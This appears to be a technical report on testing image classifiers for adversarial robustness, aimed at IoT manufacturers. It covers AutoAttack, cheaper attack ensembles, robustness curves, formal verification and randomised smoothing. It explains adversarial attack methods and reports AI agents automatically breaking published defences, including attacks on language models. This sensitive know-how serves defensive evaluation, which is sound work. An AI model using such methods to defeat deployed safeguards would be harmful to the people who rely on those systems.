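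The best agent on the research code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It got the model running for 31 of the 51 defences, made 22 differentiable, got FGSM to work on 13 and broke 11. Many attempts failed because a step in the defence had no straightforward differentiable version. In one case the agent invented a gradient that was the sum of the input pixels. When a gradient existed but pointed in a useless direction, the agent never found the remedy. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library. The attempts cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence.

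Results improved within months. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) presented the final version of the benchmark in July, in which an ensemble of agents broke 37% of the research defences and 87% of the exercises. In March 2026, *Claudini* (2026) reported that agents had devised new gradient-based attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, and proposed such automated research as the minimum test for any defence. Language models are a different target from image classifiers, but improving an attack through repeated experiments is a similar task for both. The 37% comes from models available in mid-2025, so it probably understates what agents could do by late 2026.

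In 2025, agents could write some adaptive attacks, though not reliably. A program can check whether an agent has succeeded by confirming that the altered images stay within the perturbation budget and that the model misclassifies them. It therefore makes sense for a manufacturer to let an agent try first, for a few dollars, and to call in an expert only if it fails. The agent's failure is weak evidence of robustness, since researchers have since broken more than thirty defences that had passed peer review. Models in IoT products more often have no defence, and for these the expert mainly needs to check that the gradients are usable.

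### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to avoid the most common testing mistakes without needing an expert to tune it. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

| Attack, in order of running | What it does | Most passes per image |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Raises the usual loss for 100 steps | 200 |
| Auto-PGD, targeted | Aims at nine wrong classes in turn, 100 steps each | 1,800 |
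| FAB, targeted | Looks for the smallest change that reaches each of nine wrong classes | 1,800 or more |
| Square Attack | Tries random changes and reads only the scores | 5,000 |

The second attack uses a loss that Croce and Hein designed to resist the kind of masking found in the model by Atzmon and colleagues. Its basic form, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), is

DLR = −(z_y − maxᵢ≠y zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

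where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by 100 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the loss stays the same. FAB, short for Fast Adaptive Boundary, treats the border between two classes as flat near the current image, moves towards it and repeats. It uses gradients of the raw scores, so saturated probabilities do not stop it. Square Attack needs no gradients at all.

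The attacks complement each other because they fail on different models. The table shows Croce and Hein's results for four CIFAR-10 models trained by Madry, Atzmon, Xiao, Pang and their colleagues. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

| Model | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted | FAB | Square | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
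| Madry (2018) | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Atzmon (2019) | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Xiao (2020) | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.40 |
| Pang (2020) | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.40 |

The three gradient attacks agree to within half a point on the model by Madry and colleagues, which had ordinary adversarial training, so a tester could have skipped most of the passes. On Xiao's model, FAB had no success and Square Attack did best. The first attack had almost no effect on Pang's model, but the second left it with no robustness. Two attacks with similar success rates may succeed on different images, which is why the combined figure for Xiao's model is lower than the figure for any single attack.

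Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components, mostly from papers at leading conferences. Accuracy under attack was lower than the published figure for 48 of them. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight, and one model fell from 64.25% to zero. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the published one, which its developers had obtained using PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps, or up to 72,000 passes per image. AutoAttack also lowered all nine results for randomised defences, seven of them by more than 10 points.

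Robust models take more computation to test because AutoAttack passes on to each new attack only the images that survived the earlier ones. An image that fails under the first attack takes at most 200 passes, while one that survives every attack takes at least 8,800, more than half of them in Square Attack. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports the number of passes for dozens of models. A model with a robust accuracy of 65.88% took 64.1 million passes, and a model with 1.35% took 5.4 million, about a twelfth as many. A manufacturer can therefore expect a quick test for an undefended model and a longer, more expensive one for a model that has had adversarial training.

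The standard AutoAttack settings do not suit every IoT model. They target nine wrong classes, so the model must have at least ten classes. The DLR loss requires at least three classes, and its targeted form requires at least four. A person detector has only two, so its tester can use the margin between the two scores instead. With only one wrong class to target, the gradient attacks need much less computation. The test report should state that this is no longer standard AutoAttack.

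Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, not as the strongest possible attack. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of robust image classifiers, adopted it as its standard test. It also invites adaptive attacks from outsiders, especially where AutoAttack's results suggest that it has overestimated a model's robustness.

### Two attempts to make it cheaper

In 2022 two groups published methods meant to match AutoAttack's results with much less computation. The minimum-margin attack of Gao and colleagues saves computation by attacking fewer wrong classes. It uses the plain margin, z_y − z_t, as its loss and aims at one wrong class t at a time, starting with the one that scores highest on the unaltered image. It stops if it succeeds and otherwise moves on to the next class. The quick version, MM3, tries three classes with 20 steps each, so it needs at most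 120 passes per image. It uses the adjustable step size from Auto-PGD.

The choice of loss affects how many images an attack breaks. With 20 steps of PGD, Gao and colleagues broke 5,219 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images using the plain margin loss and 5,078 using the targeted DLR loss. The DLR loss broke only two images that the plain margin loss missed.

Their main result is that MM3 matches AutoAttack and takes 3% as long. The table gives their timings on one graphics card for two adversarially trained models, one for CIFAR-10 and one for SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers.

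| Test | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 time | SVHN accuracy | SVHN time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 51.14% | 60 s | 57.68% | 166 s |
| MM3 | 46.69% | 126 s | 49.15% | 332 s |
| MM+ (nine classes, 100 steps) | 46.11% | 1,421 s | 47.29% | 4,431 s |
| AutoAttack, untargeted | 46.43% | 3,885 s | 48.44% | 11,146 s |
| AutoAttack, targeted | 46.12% | 5,970 s | 47.36% | 25,116 s |

The 3% is relative to an untargeted form of AutoAttack. Croce and Hein chose the targeted form for their final version. Compared with that form, MM3 takes about 2% of the time on CIFAR-10 but overestimates robustness by 0.57 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.79 points on SVHN. MM+ is arguably more impressive, since it matches the targeted form on both datasets in at most a quarter of the time.

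The minimum-margin attack depends entirely on gradients, so it could miss a large share of the failures in a model like Xiao's, where Square Attack found many more than the gradient attacks did. It also saves less computation when there are few classes to choose from. A two-class detector has only one possible target class, so MM3 makes a single run of 20 steps.

Adaptive Auto Attack, by Liu and colleagues, saves work in two other ways. The first is by choosing better starting points. Before each run, the attack takes a few preliminary steps to push the network's scores in a chosen direction, for example by raising the score for "cat" and lowering the one for "dog". An earlier method picked these directions at random. Liu and colleagues examined the directions that had led to successful attacks on 11 models and found that some appeared more often than others, and that these differed between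 models. Their attack therefore uses random directions in its first run, records which ones worked, and favours similar directions in later runs. On some models the best starts raised the score of the correct class, the opposite of what an attacker would try first, and they suspect gradient masking is the reason.

The attack also saves computation by giving up on difficult images. At the start of each run, it ranks the images by loss and drops those with the lowest loss, which it is least likely to break. It drops none in the first run, then raises the dropped share by 10 percentage points per run until it reaches 90%, and more slowly after that, up to 97%. The number of steps for each remaining image rises from 25 in the first run to as many as 50. Dropped images count as robust, so dropping one that the attack could have broken inflates the robustness score.

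On all 47 models, Adaptive Auto Attack gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack, by about 0.1 points on average. It used about a tenth as many forward passes and a fifth as many backward passes. Much of the saving in forward passes probably comes from leaving out Square Attack, which needs up to 5,000 for every surviving image. The table lists four of the CIFAR-10 models by the names of their defences, with passes in millions.

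| Defence | Published | AutoAttack | Passes | Adaptive Auto Attack | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ULAT, largest model | 65.87% | 65.88% | 64.1 | 65.78% | 6.7 |
| TRADES | 56.43% | 53.08% | 52.4 | 53.01% | 5.4 |
| Feature Scatter | 60.60% | 36.62% | 38.2 | 36.31% | 16.5 |
| Regularization | 77.68% | 1.35% | 5.4 | 0.89% | 3.3 |

The saving is smallest on the last two models, where a careful test matters most because their published figures were badly wrong. On the Regularization model, 100 steps of PGD left accuracy at 52.77%, so a tester who relied on PGD would have found only about a third of the full drop from the published figure.

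Neither method has displaced AutoAttack. In September 2026, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still described it as the standard tool of RobustBench. One likely reason is that researchers want figures they can compare with published ones, and a difference of 0.1 points is too small to justify a new standard. The time saved is also modest in absolute terms. By Gao and colleagues' timings, the targeted AutoAttack would take about ten minutes for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and MM3 about 13 seconds. Ten minutes matters mainly to a developer who tests a model after each of 100 rounds of training, which is one of the uses Gao and colleagues had in mind. Later researchers have tried to save time with attack ensembles that have adjustable budgets.

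### Whether AutoAttack is too severe for undefended models

Most models in IoT products have had no adversarial training, and critics argue that AutoAttack is not very informative about such models because nearly all of them fail it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compared 326 image classifiers on nine qualities, including adversarial robustness, which it measured as the share of clean accuracy that a model kept under attack. The average was 0.20 with a combination of FGSM and PGD (standard deviation 0.11) and 0.04 with AutoAttack (standard deviation 0.03).

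This caused a problem for their overall ranking, which scores each model by its distance from the average in standard deviations. The few adversarially trained models kept 0.6 to 0.7 of their accuracy under AutoAttack, about 20 standard deviations above the average. Adversarial robustness therefore outweighed the other eight qualities, and the top five models were all adversarially trained. Hesse and colleagues kept FGSM and PGD for their main results, though they note that different weights would also have solved the problem and that almost none of their other conclusions would have changed.

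*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) had already called the test unrealistically strong at ε = 8/255. Its main evidence was that even simple detectors could recognise nearly all of the altered images, so real attacks of this kind would seldom succeed. This helps only a device that has such a detector, and an attacker who knows about the detector can try to evade both it and the classifier. Carlini and Wagner had bypassed ten detection methods this way by 2017.

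The collapse in scores is harder to blame on the test, because a successful attack is conclusive. A model that scores 0.04 really is that weak at that budget. A weaker attack spreads the scores out, but partly because it fails on some models for reasons unrelated to robustness. In Hesse and colleagues' own results, models trained with a long modern recipe called A1, which does not use adversarial examples, kept 0.47 of their accuracy under FGSM and PGD, close to the 0.52 of the adversarially trained models. Under AutoAttack, the A1 models kept 0.05 and the adversarially trained ones 0.68. The adversarially trained models scored higher under AutoAttack than under the weaker attacks, which suggests that the two tests also differed in budget or other settings, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, a buyer who relied on the weaker test could have concluded that the A1 models were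 nearly as robust as the adversarially trained ones.

A better way to rank undefended models is to keep the strong attack and reduce ε until the scores spread out. A tester can also use FAB or the C&W search to compare the smallest changes that alter each model's labels. Undefended person detectors may not need a much smaller ε, since the one Costa and Pinto tested kept some of its accuracy under Square Attack with changes of about a third of 8/255.

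## How much a cheaper test misses

A tester who lowers ε until the scores spread out still has to choose one value, and a slightly different value may rank the models differently. Plotting robust accuracy against ε avoids that choice. The gap between the curve for a low-compute attack and the curve for a stronger test also measures what the low-compute attack misses.

### Robustness–perturbation curves

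Let d(x) be the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation that an attack has found for image x, with d(x) = 0 if the model already misclassifies the unaltered image. The robustness–perturbation curve is

ρ(ε) = share of test images with d(x) > ε.

The curve starts at the clean accuracy and cannot rise as ε grows. One run of an attack that searches for the smallest change that causes an error, such as FAB or the C&W search, gives the whole curve.

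In the invented example below, a manufacturer compares two person detectors at five budgets. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

| Detector | ε = 0 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 85 | 70 | 35 | 5 |
| B | 84 | 76 | 68 | 52 | 25 |

A leads B by two points at 2/255, but the curves cross before 4/255, where B leads by 17. Both results are accurate, but a manufacturer that tested only at 2/255 would not know how quickly A fails at larger perturbations.

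The ranking of published models can also change with the attack budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) compares two CIFAR-10 models, one trained by Wang and colleagues and the other by Maini and colleagues. At the usual L2 budget of 0.5, Wang's model keeps 70.3% accuracy and Maini's keeps 58.9%. At larger budgets Maini's model is more accurate, and the area under its whole curve of accuracy against budget is about 1.5% larger. The paper also ranks 20 CIFAR-10 models with AutoAttack at ten L2 budgets, and 17 of them move by at least five places across those rankings.

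The choice of norm can matter even more. A model by Gowal and colleagues ranked first of the 20 models under the L∞ norm but in the bottom half under L0, L2 and L1 (the sum of the absolute changes). A small sticker in front of a camera changes a few pixels by a lot, which is closer to an L0 attack than to an L∞ one, so a high L∞ ranking is weak evidence that a model can withstand stickers.

The area under a curve is a convenient summary, but it averages over budgets that may not matter to a device's owner. An owner who knows roughly how large a change an attacker could make should read the curve at that budget.

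### The gap to the best known attack

A weak attack finds larger perturbations than necessary, so its curve lies too high. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) scored attacks by how far their curves lie above the best known curve. They ran 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, with the same limit on passes for each. They kept the best adversarial example each attack found for an image, even if the attack later moved on to a worse one. They then built the best known curve from the smallest perturbation that any attack had found for each image.

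Let A be the area under one attack's curve and A* the area under the best known curve. Both areas run from zero to ε₀, the budget at which the best known curve reaches zero. The score, called optimality, is

optimality = (ρ(0)·ε₀ − A) / (ρ(0)·ε₀ − A*).

An attack that never succeeded would leave an area of ρ(0)·ε₀ and score 0. An attack that matches the best known result on every image scores 1.

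Suppose a model classifies four test images correctly, and the smallest known changes that fool it are 1, 2, 3 and 4 brightness steps. An attack that uses less computation needs 1, 3, 4 and 6 steps on the same images. ε₀ is 4, and because clean accuracy is 100%, ρ(0)·ε₀ is also 4. Each area is the average of the four changes, with anything above 4 counted as 4. The best known area is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/4 = 2.5, and this attack's area is (1 + 3 + 4 + 4)/4 = 3. Its optimality is (4 − 3)/(4 − 2.5), or 67%.

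At a budget of one step, both attacks give a robust accuracy of 75%, so the one that needs less compute appears to miss nothing. At three steps, that attack gives 50%, while the best known figure is 25%. The optimality score measures this difference without depending on the budget the tester chose.

An attack can also be weaker because of how it is coded. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, report that Auto-PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. They attribute such differences to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. A manufacturer that used the weaker version could run many more steps and still get a misleading result, so it should first check its software on a model whose robustness others have measured.

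Optimality measures how close an attack comes to the best known curve, which is only the best result this pool of attacks could produce. If every attack in the pool fails on an image for the same reason, such as a misleading gradient, they can all score 100% and still miss an adversarial example. The gap between the best known curve and the model's true robustness is therefore unknown.

### Buying the most optimality per pass

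AttackBench gives every attack the same number of passes and scores each one separately. A tester would rather combine attacks that succeed on different images, and stop each one when it no longer helps. Scionis and colleagues worked out how to divide a fixed number of passes among attacks combined this way.

The researchers started with seven attacks that look for the smallest perturbation, including a version of Auto-PGD that they adapted to do so. Every attack could aim at up to nine wrong classes, and five of the seven could restart from up to five random points. The researchers ran the attacks on 17 models for up to 1,000 passes per run and recorded how the smallest perturbation found shrank along the way. They could then calculate the optimality of any combination from these records without running it again.

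The selection is greedy and starts with no attacks. Each round, it compares every way to add an attack or extend one already chosen, and picks the option with the largest gain in average optimality per extra pass. For example, an option that adds 2 points for 200 passes beats one that adds 3 points for 600. An attack adds nothing if the chosen attacks already break the same images in as few passes, however strong it is alone. The selection stops when the passes run out or no option helps. It doesn't guarantee the best possible combination, which would take far too long to find.

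The researchers stopped their attack ensembles at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image. Each larger ensemble contains the smaller ones, so a tester can start with 4,000 passes and continue later without wasting them. Under the L∞ norm, the smallest ensemble uses 800 passes for an attack called Fast Minimum-Norm and the other 3,200 for two forms of the adapted Auto-PGD, more than half of them for restarts.

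The full set contained 30 published defences, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each. Of these models, 17 were used to choose the attacks and the other 13 were kept as a check. Average optimality on the 13 was within 0.4 percentage points of the figure for the 17, so the ensembles' performance was not limited to the models used to build them. The table compares the ensembles with AutoAttack, the standard combination of four attacks, on the 13 models.

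| Norm | AutoAttack, average optimality | 4,000 passes | 12,000 passes | Models where 12,000 passes match or beat AutoAttack over the whole curve | The same at the standard ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| L2 | 97.1% | 98.8% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| L∞ | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.6% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

AutoAttack has no L0 version in this comparison. The ensembles' own optimality under L0 was 98.1% to 99.8% at 12,000 passes.

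The ensembles' advantage over AutoAttack is clearest under L2. At the standard perturbation budget, even 4,000 passes matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models, and 12,000 passes lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack did. On one ImageNet model, robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the largest ensemble.

The ensemble does less well under L∞, the norm that most published tests use. At the standard budget, AutoAttack took about 5,100 passes per image on average and gave robust accuracy 0.2 points lower on average than the ensemble did with 12,000. A tester who wants only one L∞ figure therefore has little reason to switch to the ensemble. With 4,000 passes, about a fifth fewer than AutoAttack, the ensemble overestimated robust accuracy relative to AutoAttack by about 0.3 points on average and 1.5 at worst.

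The ensemble produces a whole curve for that amount of computation, whereas AutoAttack produces one point. To draw AutoAttack's curve, Scionis and colleagues had to run it at ten budgets and join the results with straight lines. Where the real curve dips below those lines, AutoAttack looks slightly weaker than it is, so small differences in optimality deserve some caution.

A test with few passes can also be enough to reject a model. Suppose a manufacturer has tested its current model with 12,000 passes per image and is considering a replacement. If the replacement's curve is already below the current model's after 4,000 passes, the manufacturer can skip the other 8,000, because more passes can only lower the curve further. Scionis and colleagues show such a case with two CIFAR-10 models. The rejection relies on the current model's measured curve, which is also an upper bound that a new attack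 could lower.

None of the 30 models came from an IoT product. They were full-precision defences for small colour photographs or ImageNet pictures, and the attacks all needed gradients. A microcontroller model with two classes, 8-bit arithmetic and no adversarial training differs from them in all three respects. With only one wrong class, for instance, the extra runs aimed at other classes would have no other class to target. The figure of 4,000 passes also excludes running the whole pool on 17 models to choose the ensemble. A manufacturer with many similar models could repeat that selection on its own networks. For one or two models, it would be simpler to run the whole pool.

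### Predicting from a shallow test which models will weaken

In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that models' scores on a quick attack are useless for predicting which of them will weaken under a thorough one. This matters to someone choosing among dozens of networks, who may want to run the quick attack on all of them and the thorough one only on those that score best.

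The experiment covered 42 pretrained encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features, each with a simple classifier on top. The quick test used 10-step PGD and the thorough test used 200-step PGD, both with five restarts at each of two step sizes. The quick test took about 200 passes per image and the thorough one about 4,000. Both allowed perturbations with an L2 size of up to 0.25. One encoder, ViT-B/16, withstood the attack on 60.1% of images in the quick test and 8.4% in the thorough one. Another, DINO ViT-S/16, dropped by only 2.0 percentage points. Across all 42 encoders, the rank correlation between the quick-test score and the size of the drop was −0.006, or almost no relationship.

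The quick test contains better information than its final score. For each image, Huang and colleagues recorded how far the correct class led its nearest rival, how much of that lead the gradient predicted a single step could remove, and how much one step and ten steps actually removed. They defined drift as

drift = (reduction after ten steps − reduction after one step) / reduction predicted by the gradient.

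If the lead is 5, the gradient predicts a reduction of 4, one step achieves 3 and ten steps achieve 4.5, the drift is (4.5 − 3)/4, or 0.375. The attack still fails because a lead of 0.5 remains. A large drift means the attack reduced the lead much further by changing direction after the first step, so more steps may well reduce it again.

An encoder's median drift had a rank correlation of 0.811 with its later drop. Seventeen of the 42 encoders were fragile, losing at least 20 points under the thorough test. If a tester could run that test on only 11 encoders, choosing those with the most drift would catch 11 fragile ones, while choosing those with the best quick-test scores would catch five, about as many as picking at random. The correlation was 0.882 on 11 further encoders and 0.819 under an L∞ budget.

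The correlation is less certain than 42 models might suggest, because many of them belong to the same families. When Huang and colleagues allowed for this, the 95% interval ran from 0.423 to 0.945. Drift also can't replace the thorough test, because it ranks models without predicting their robust accuracy. Four encoders with adversarial training showed no drop between the two tests at this budget, so the method matters mainly for undefended models. Most IoT models are undefended, but most networks in the pool were far too big for a microcontroller.

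The thorough test took about 19 times as long as the quick one. This hardly matters for a single small model, because at the 10,000 passes a second assumed earlier, 4,000 passes for each of 1,000 images take under seven minutes. Drift is more useful to a company choosing a starting network from a large public collection or comparing hundreds of training runs.

### More steps or more inputs

Attack error, from adversarial examples that the attack misses, always makes a model look safer, whereas sampling error, from testing only some of the inputs a device will see, can go either way. If p is the measured robust accuracy and n the number of independent test images, the 95% margin of error from sampling is approximately

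1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The margin of error is widest at p = 50%, where it is about ±10 percentage points with 100 images, ±3 with 1,000 and ±1 with 10,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many images.

Testing on more images narrows the margin of error but does not correct for a weak attack. If Huang and colleagues had run only their 10-step attack on ViT-B/16, with 10,000 images, they would have reported a robust accuracy of about 60%, with a margin of one percentage point. The 200-step attack shows that the true figure is at most about 8%.

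The opposite mistake is to keep running an attack that has stopped improving. Four million passes can cover 1,000 images at 4,000 passes each, or 333 images at 12,000. On the 13 held-out models of Scionis and colleagues, going from 4,000 to 12,000 passes lowered L∞ robust accuracy at the standard budget by about 0.1 points on average and 0.6 at most. Cutting the sample to 333 images would widen the margin of error from about 3 points to more than 5. For models like these, testing more images is clearly the better use of the passes.

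A small pilot can show which case applies. The tester runs the planned attack on 200 images, then runs a much longer version on the images that survive. If the longer attack breaks another 20, the planned attack overestimates robustness by about 10 points and needs more steps. If it breaks none, the difference is probably below 1.5 points, and adding images will help more than adding steps. The pilot compares an attack only with a longer version of itself, so the tester should also try a different kind of attack, ideally one that does not use gradients. If that attack breaks many of the surviving images, the tester should spend the money on finding out why the first attack failed, rather than on more steps or images.

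Two attacks can be compared more precisely than the sampling margin suggests if they run on the same images. If one breaks one more image than the other out of 1,000, the model's robust accuracy under that attack is exactly 0.1 percentage points lower on that set. The sampling margin matters when the tester estimates how the model will do on other images.

The formula assumes that the images are independent, but frames from camera footage often aren't. A thousand frames from one minute in one lobby show the same few people under the same light, and may provide little more information than a handful of separate photographs. New images also require work from the manufacturer beyond computing time, since somebody has to collect and label them. For a product that will be installed in many kinds of rooms, a few hundred images from different rooms are likely to be more useful than thousands from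 one.

### Proof as the bound from the other side

Formal verification supplies the lower bound on robust accuracy that attacks cannot give, by proving for individual images that no perturbation within the budget can change the label. The share of images that the model classifies correctly and for which such a proof exists is the certified accuracy, so

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ robust accuracy measured by attack.

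The simplest method, interval bound propagation, tracks the lowest and highest value that each number in the network can take. Suppose one neuron computes 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.3 and reports a person if the result is above zero. For the inputs x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, the result is 0.5. If each input may change by 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. The lowest possible result combines the smallest x₁ with the largest x₂:

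2 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2.

This is still above zero, so one short calculation covers every permitted change. With a budget of 0.2, the lowest result is 2 × 0.4 − 0.6 − 0.3 = −0.1, and the proof fails. The calculation is exact for a single neuron, so here the failed proof also gives an adversarial example.

In a larger network, a proof may fail even though the network is robust. Suppose two neurons both copy an input that lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and the next neuron subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always zero, but interval propagation treats the copies as unrelated and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. This extra width builds up from layer to layer until the ranges are too wide to prove anything.

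Better methods track some of the relationships between neurons. They can also split the problem into cases, such as one where a neuron is active and one where it is not, and bound each case separately, but the number of cases can grow exponentially. Exact verification is NP-hard (Xu and Singh, 2025, *Compression Aware Certified Training*), so no known method is fast on every network.

*Efficient Robustness Verification of the Deep Neural Networks for Smart IoT Devices* (2022) introduced WiNR, an early verification tool for IoT. WiNR replaced the network with linear approximations and solved the resulting linear programming problem. When a proof failed, it could generate an adversarial example. It could check a network of more than 10,000 neurons on one image within a minute, with an average false-positive probability of 6.28%. At a minute each, 1,000 images would take almost 17 hours. Although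 the title refers to IoT devices, the tests used standard sets of clothing pictures, small photographs and traffic signs.

Verifiers have since improved, as an annual competition shows. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), includes results for small image classifiers trained to make proofs easier. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, which also won the competition, had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

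| Network and L∞ budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images unresolved after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wider version, 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| Seven-layer, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| Wider version, 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

If the verifier settled all the other images, the first network's true robust accuracy is between 66.04% and 72.62%, depending on how many of the unresolved images are robust. For the wider version, the range is 60.28% to 74.61%. The ranges overlap, so the wider network's lower certified accuracy doesn't show that it is less robust. It may only be harder to verify. Running the verifier on just its 1,433 unresolved images, one after another, would take nearly 17 days.

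The guarantee also lowers ordinary accuracy. At 8/255, the certified networks misclassify more than 40% of unaltered images, and the verifier can prove robustness for only about 35% of all images. The best CIFAR-10 models tested by Scionis and colleagues classified almost 68% correctly under attack at the same budget, though without proof. For most products, these uncertified models are the better ones to ship. A two-class detector may be easier to certify than a ten-class model, but these results do not show whether it is.

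Ladner and colleagues also list harder and more practical problems. One uses a network with 138 million parameters and changes ranging from one pixel to all 150,528 input values. Another uses traffic-sign classifiers with weights mostly restricted to +1 and −1, designed for devices with little computing power. A third is to check whether an indoor robot still recognises an object when its camera moves, which is closer to what happens to real devices. But the movements are around a hundredth of a millimetre, far less than a door camera moves when somebody slams the door.

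A proof's reliability depends on the program that produces it. In the competition, an early prototype returned 955 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The fourth-placed tool returned 94, and the winner returned one. Rounding can also invalidate a proof, because many verifiers' proofs hold for exact arithmetic, while computers use approximate numbers. A manufacturer that relies on a certificate should check a sample of the results with a second verifier and also run attacks on the images reported as robust.

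The proof must also cover the version of the model that runs on the device, because a certificate for a 32-bit model doesn't establish the robustness of its 8-bit version. Xu and Singh trained a CIFAR-10 network with an established method for certified robustness and obtained 35.13% certified accuracy at 8/255. Converting the network to 8-bit integers reduced this to 1.12%, although it still classified 42.18% of unaltered images correctly. Their own method, CACTUS, also trains the network to tolerate small changes in its weights, such as those caused by rounding. Its certified accuracy was 32.65% before conversion and 28.81% after.

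A manufacturer that has the model's weights can combine attacks with verification. It would attack every image first, because attacks take little compute and an image that an attack breaks needs no proof. It would then run a verifier with a time limit on the remaining images. The test report can then list the shares of images broken, proved safe and still unknown. A large unknown share is a reason to try stronger attacks before giving the verifier more time.

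### Randomised smoothing

Verifiers have trouble with large networks because they reason about what happens inside them. Randomised smoothing avoids this by running the network many times on noisy copies of an image and taking the most common label. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, explain the standard method. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ produces the winning label with probability at least p, where p is above one half, no change with an L2 size smaller than

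R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result of the vote. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and R about 0.32.

An L2 change of 0.32, the full radius, alters each pixel of the lift panel's image by 0.32/96, or about 0.003, if it is spread evenly over all 9,216 pixels. That is less than one of the 255 brightness steps, whereas an L∞ test often allows eight.

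The tester has to estimate p by sampling, which typically takes 10,000 to 100,000 passes per image for a tight estimate. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time needed to certify 50,000 ImageNet images, with up to 100,000 samples each, at more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. The guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong, which the tester chooses in advance. In practice, the network usually has to train on noisy images first, which can lower its accuracy on clean ones.

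For an IoT device, a bigger obstacle is that the certificate covers the vote and not the original network, so the product must take the vote every time it makes a decision. At 740 milliseconds a pass, the lift panel would need over two hours to certify a single frame with 10,000 passes. Even the 50 passes that *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) uses for the label alone would take 37 seconds, which is too long for a passenger to wait.

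Newer methods reduce computation by weakening the guarantee or approximating the calculation. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* reduces the number of passes from 2,000 to 51 by replacing most of the sampling with a predictor that needs little computation. It limits the average error rate across inputs but no longer gives a separate guarantee for each one. A version that falls back on the full method when the predictor fails keeps all the original certificates but is only 2.4 times as fast.

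Lin and colleagues report speedups of up to 494 times on two small computers, the Jetson Orin Nano and the Raspberry Pi 4. Their method treats the network as linear near the image and calculates the effect of noise from that approximation, instead of running the network repeatedly on noisy copies. They argue theoretically that the certificates remain valid. But the remaining sampling measures the uncertainty of the simplified model, and a strongly curved network could behave differently from its approximation. A tester who needs a guarantee should compare a sample of these certificates with the slow method on a workstation. Both computers are also far more powerful than a microcontroller with a few hundred kilobytes of memory.

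## Attack generators trained once and used many times

PGD, the C&W attack and the verifiers start afresh on every image, however many similar images they have already processed. An attack generator is a network that learns from earlier images how to perturb the next one. Training it takes many passes, but it then needs only one forward pass for each new image. For n images, the costs are

iterative attack: n × many passes
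generator: training + n × one pass.

The generator uses less computation if n is large enough. It also has to find about as many failures as the iterative attack.

### One perturbation for every image

The extreme case is a universal perturbation, a single pattern that changes the label of most images when added to them. Once an attacker has the pattern, attacking a new image takes one addition per pixel and no pass through any network. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, define such a pattern v by two conditions:

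‖v‖ ≤ ξ and P(f(x + v) ≠ f(x)) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here ξ is the perturbation budget and 1 − δ is the attacker's target fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted label changes. The fooling rate differs slightly from the attack success rate because it also counts images the model had already misclassified.

Their algorithm starts with v = 0 and works through a set of images. For each image that keeps its label when v is added, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change that alters the label, adds that change to v and projects v back into the budget. Each adjustment can undo an earlier success, so the algorithm goes through the set several times, until v changes the labels of the desired share of images.

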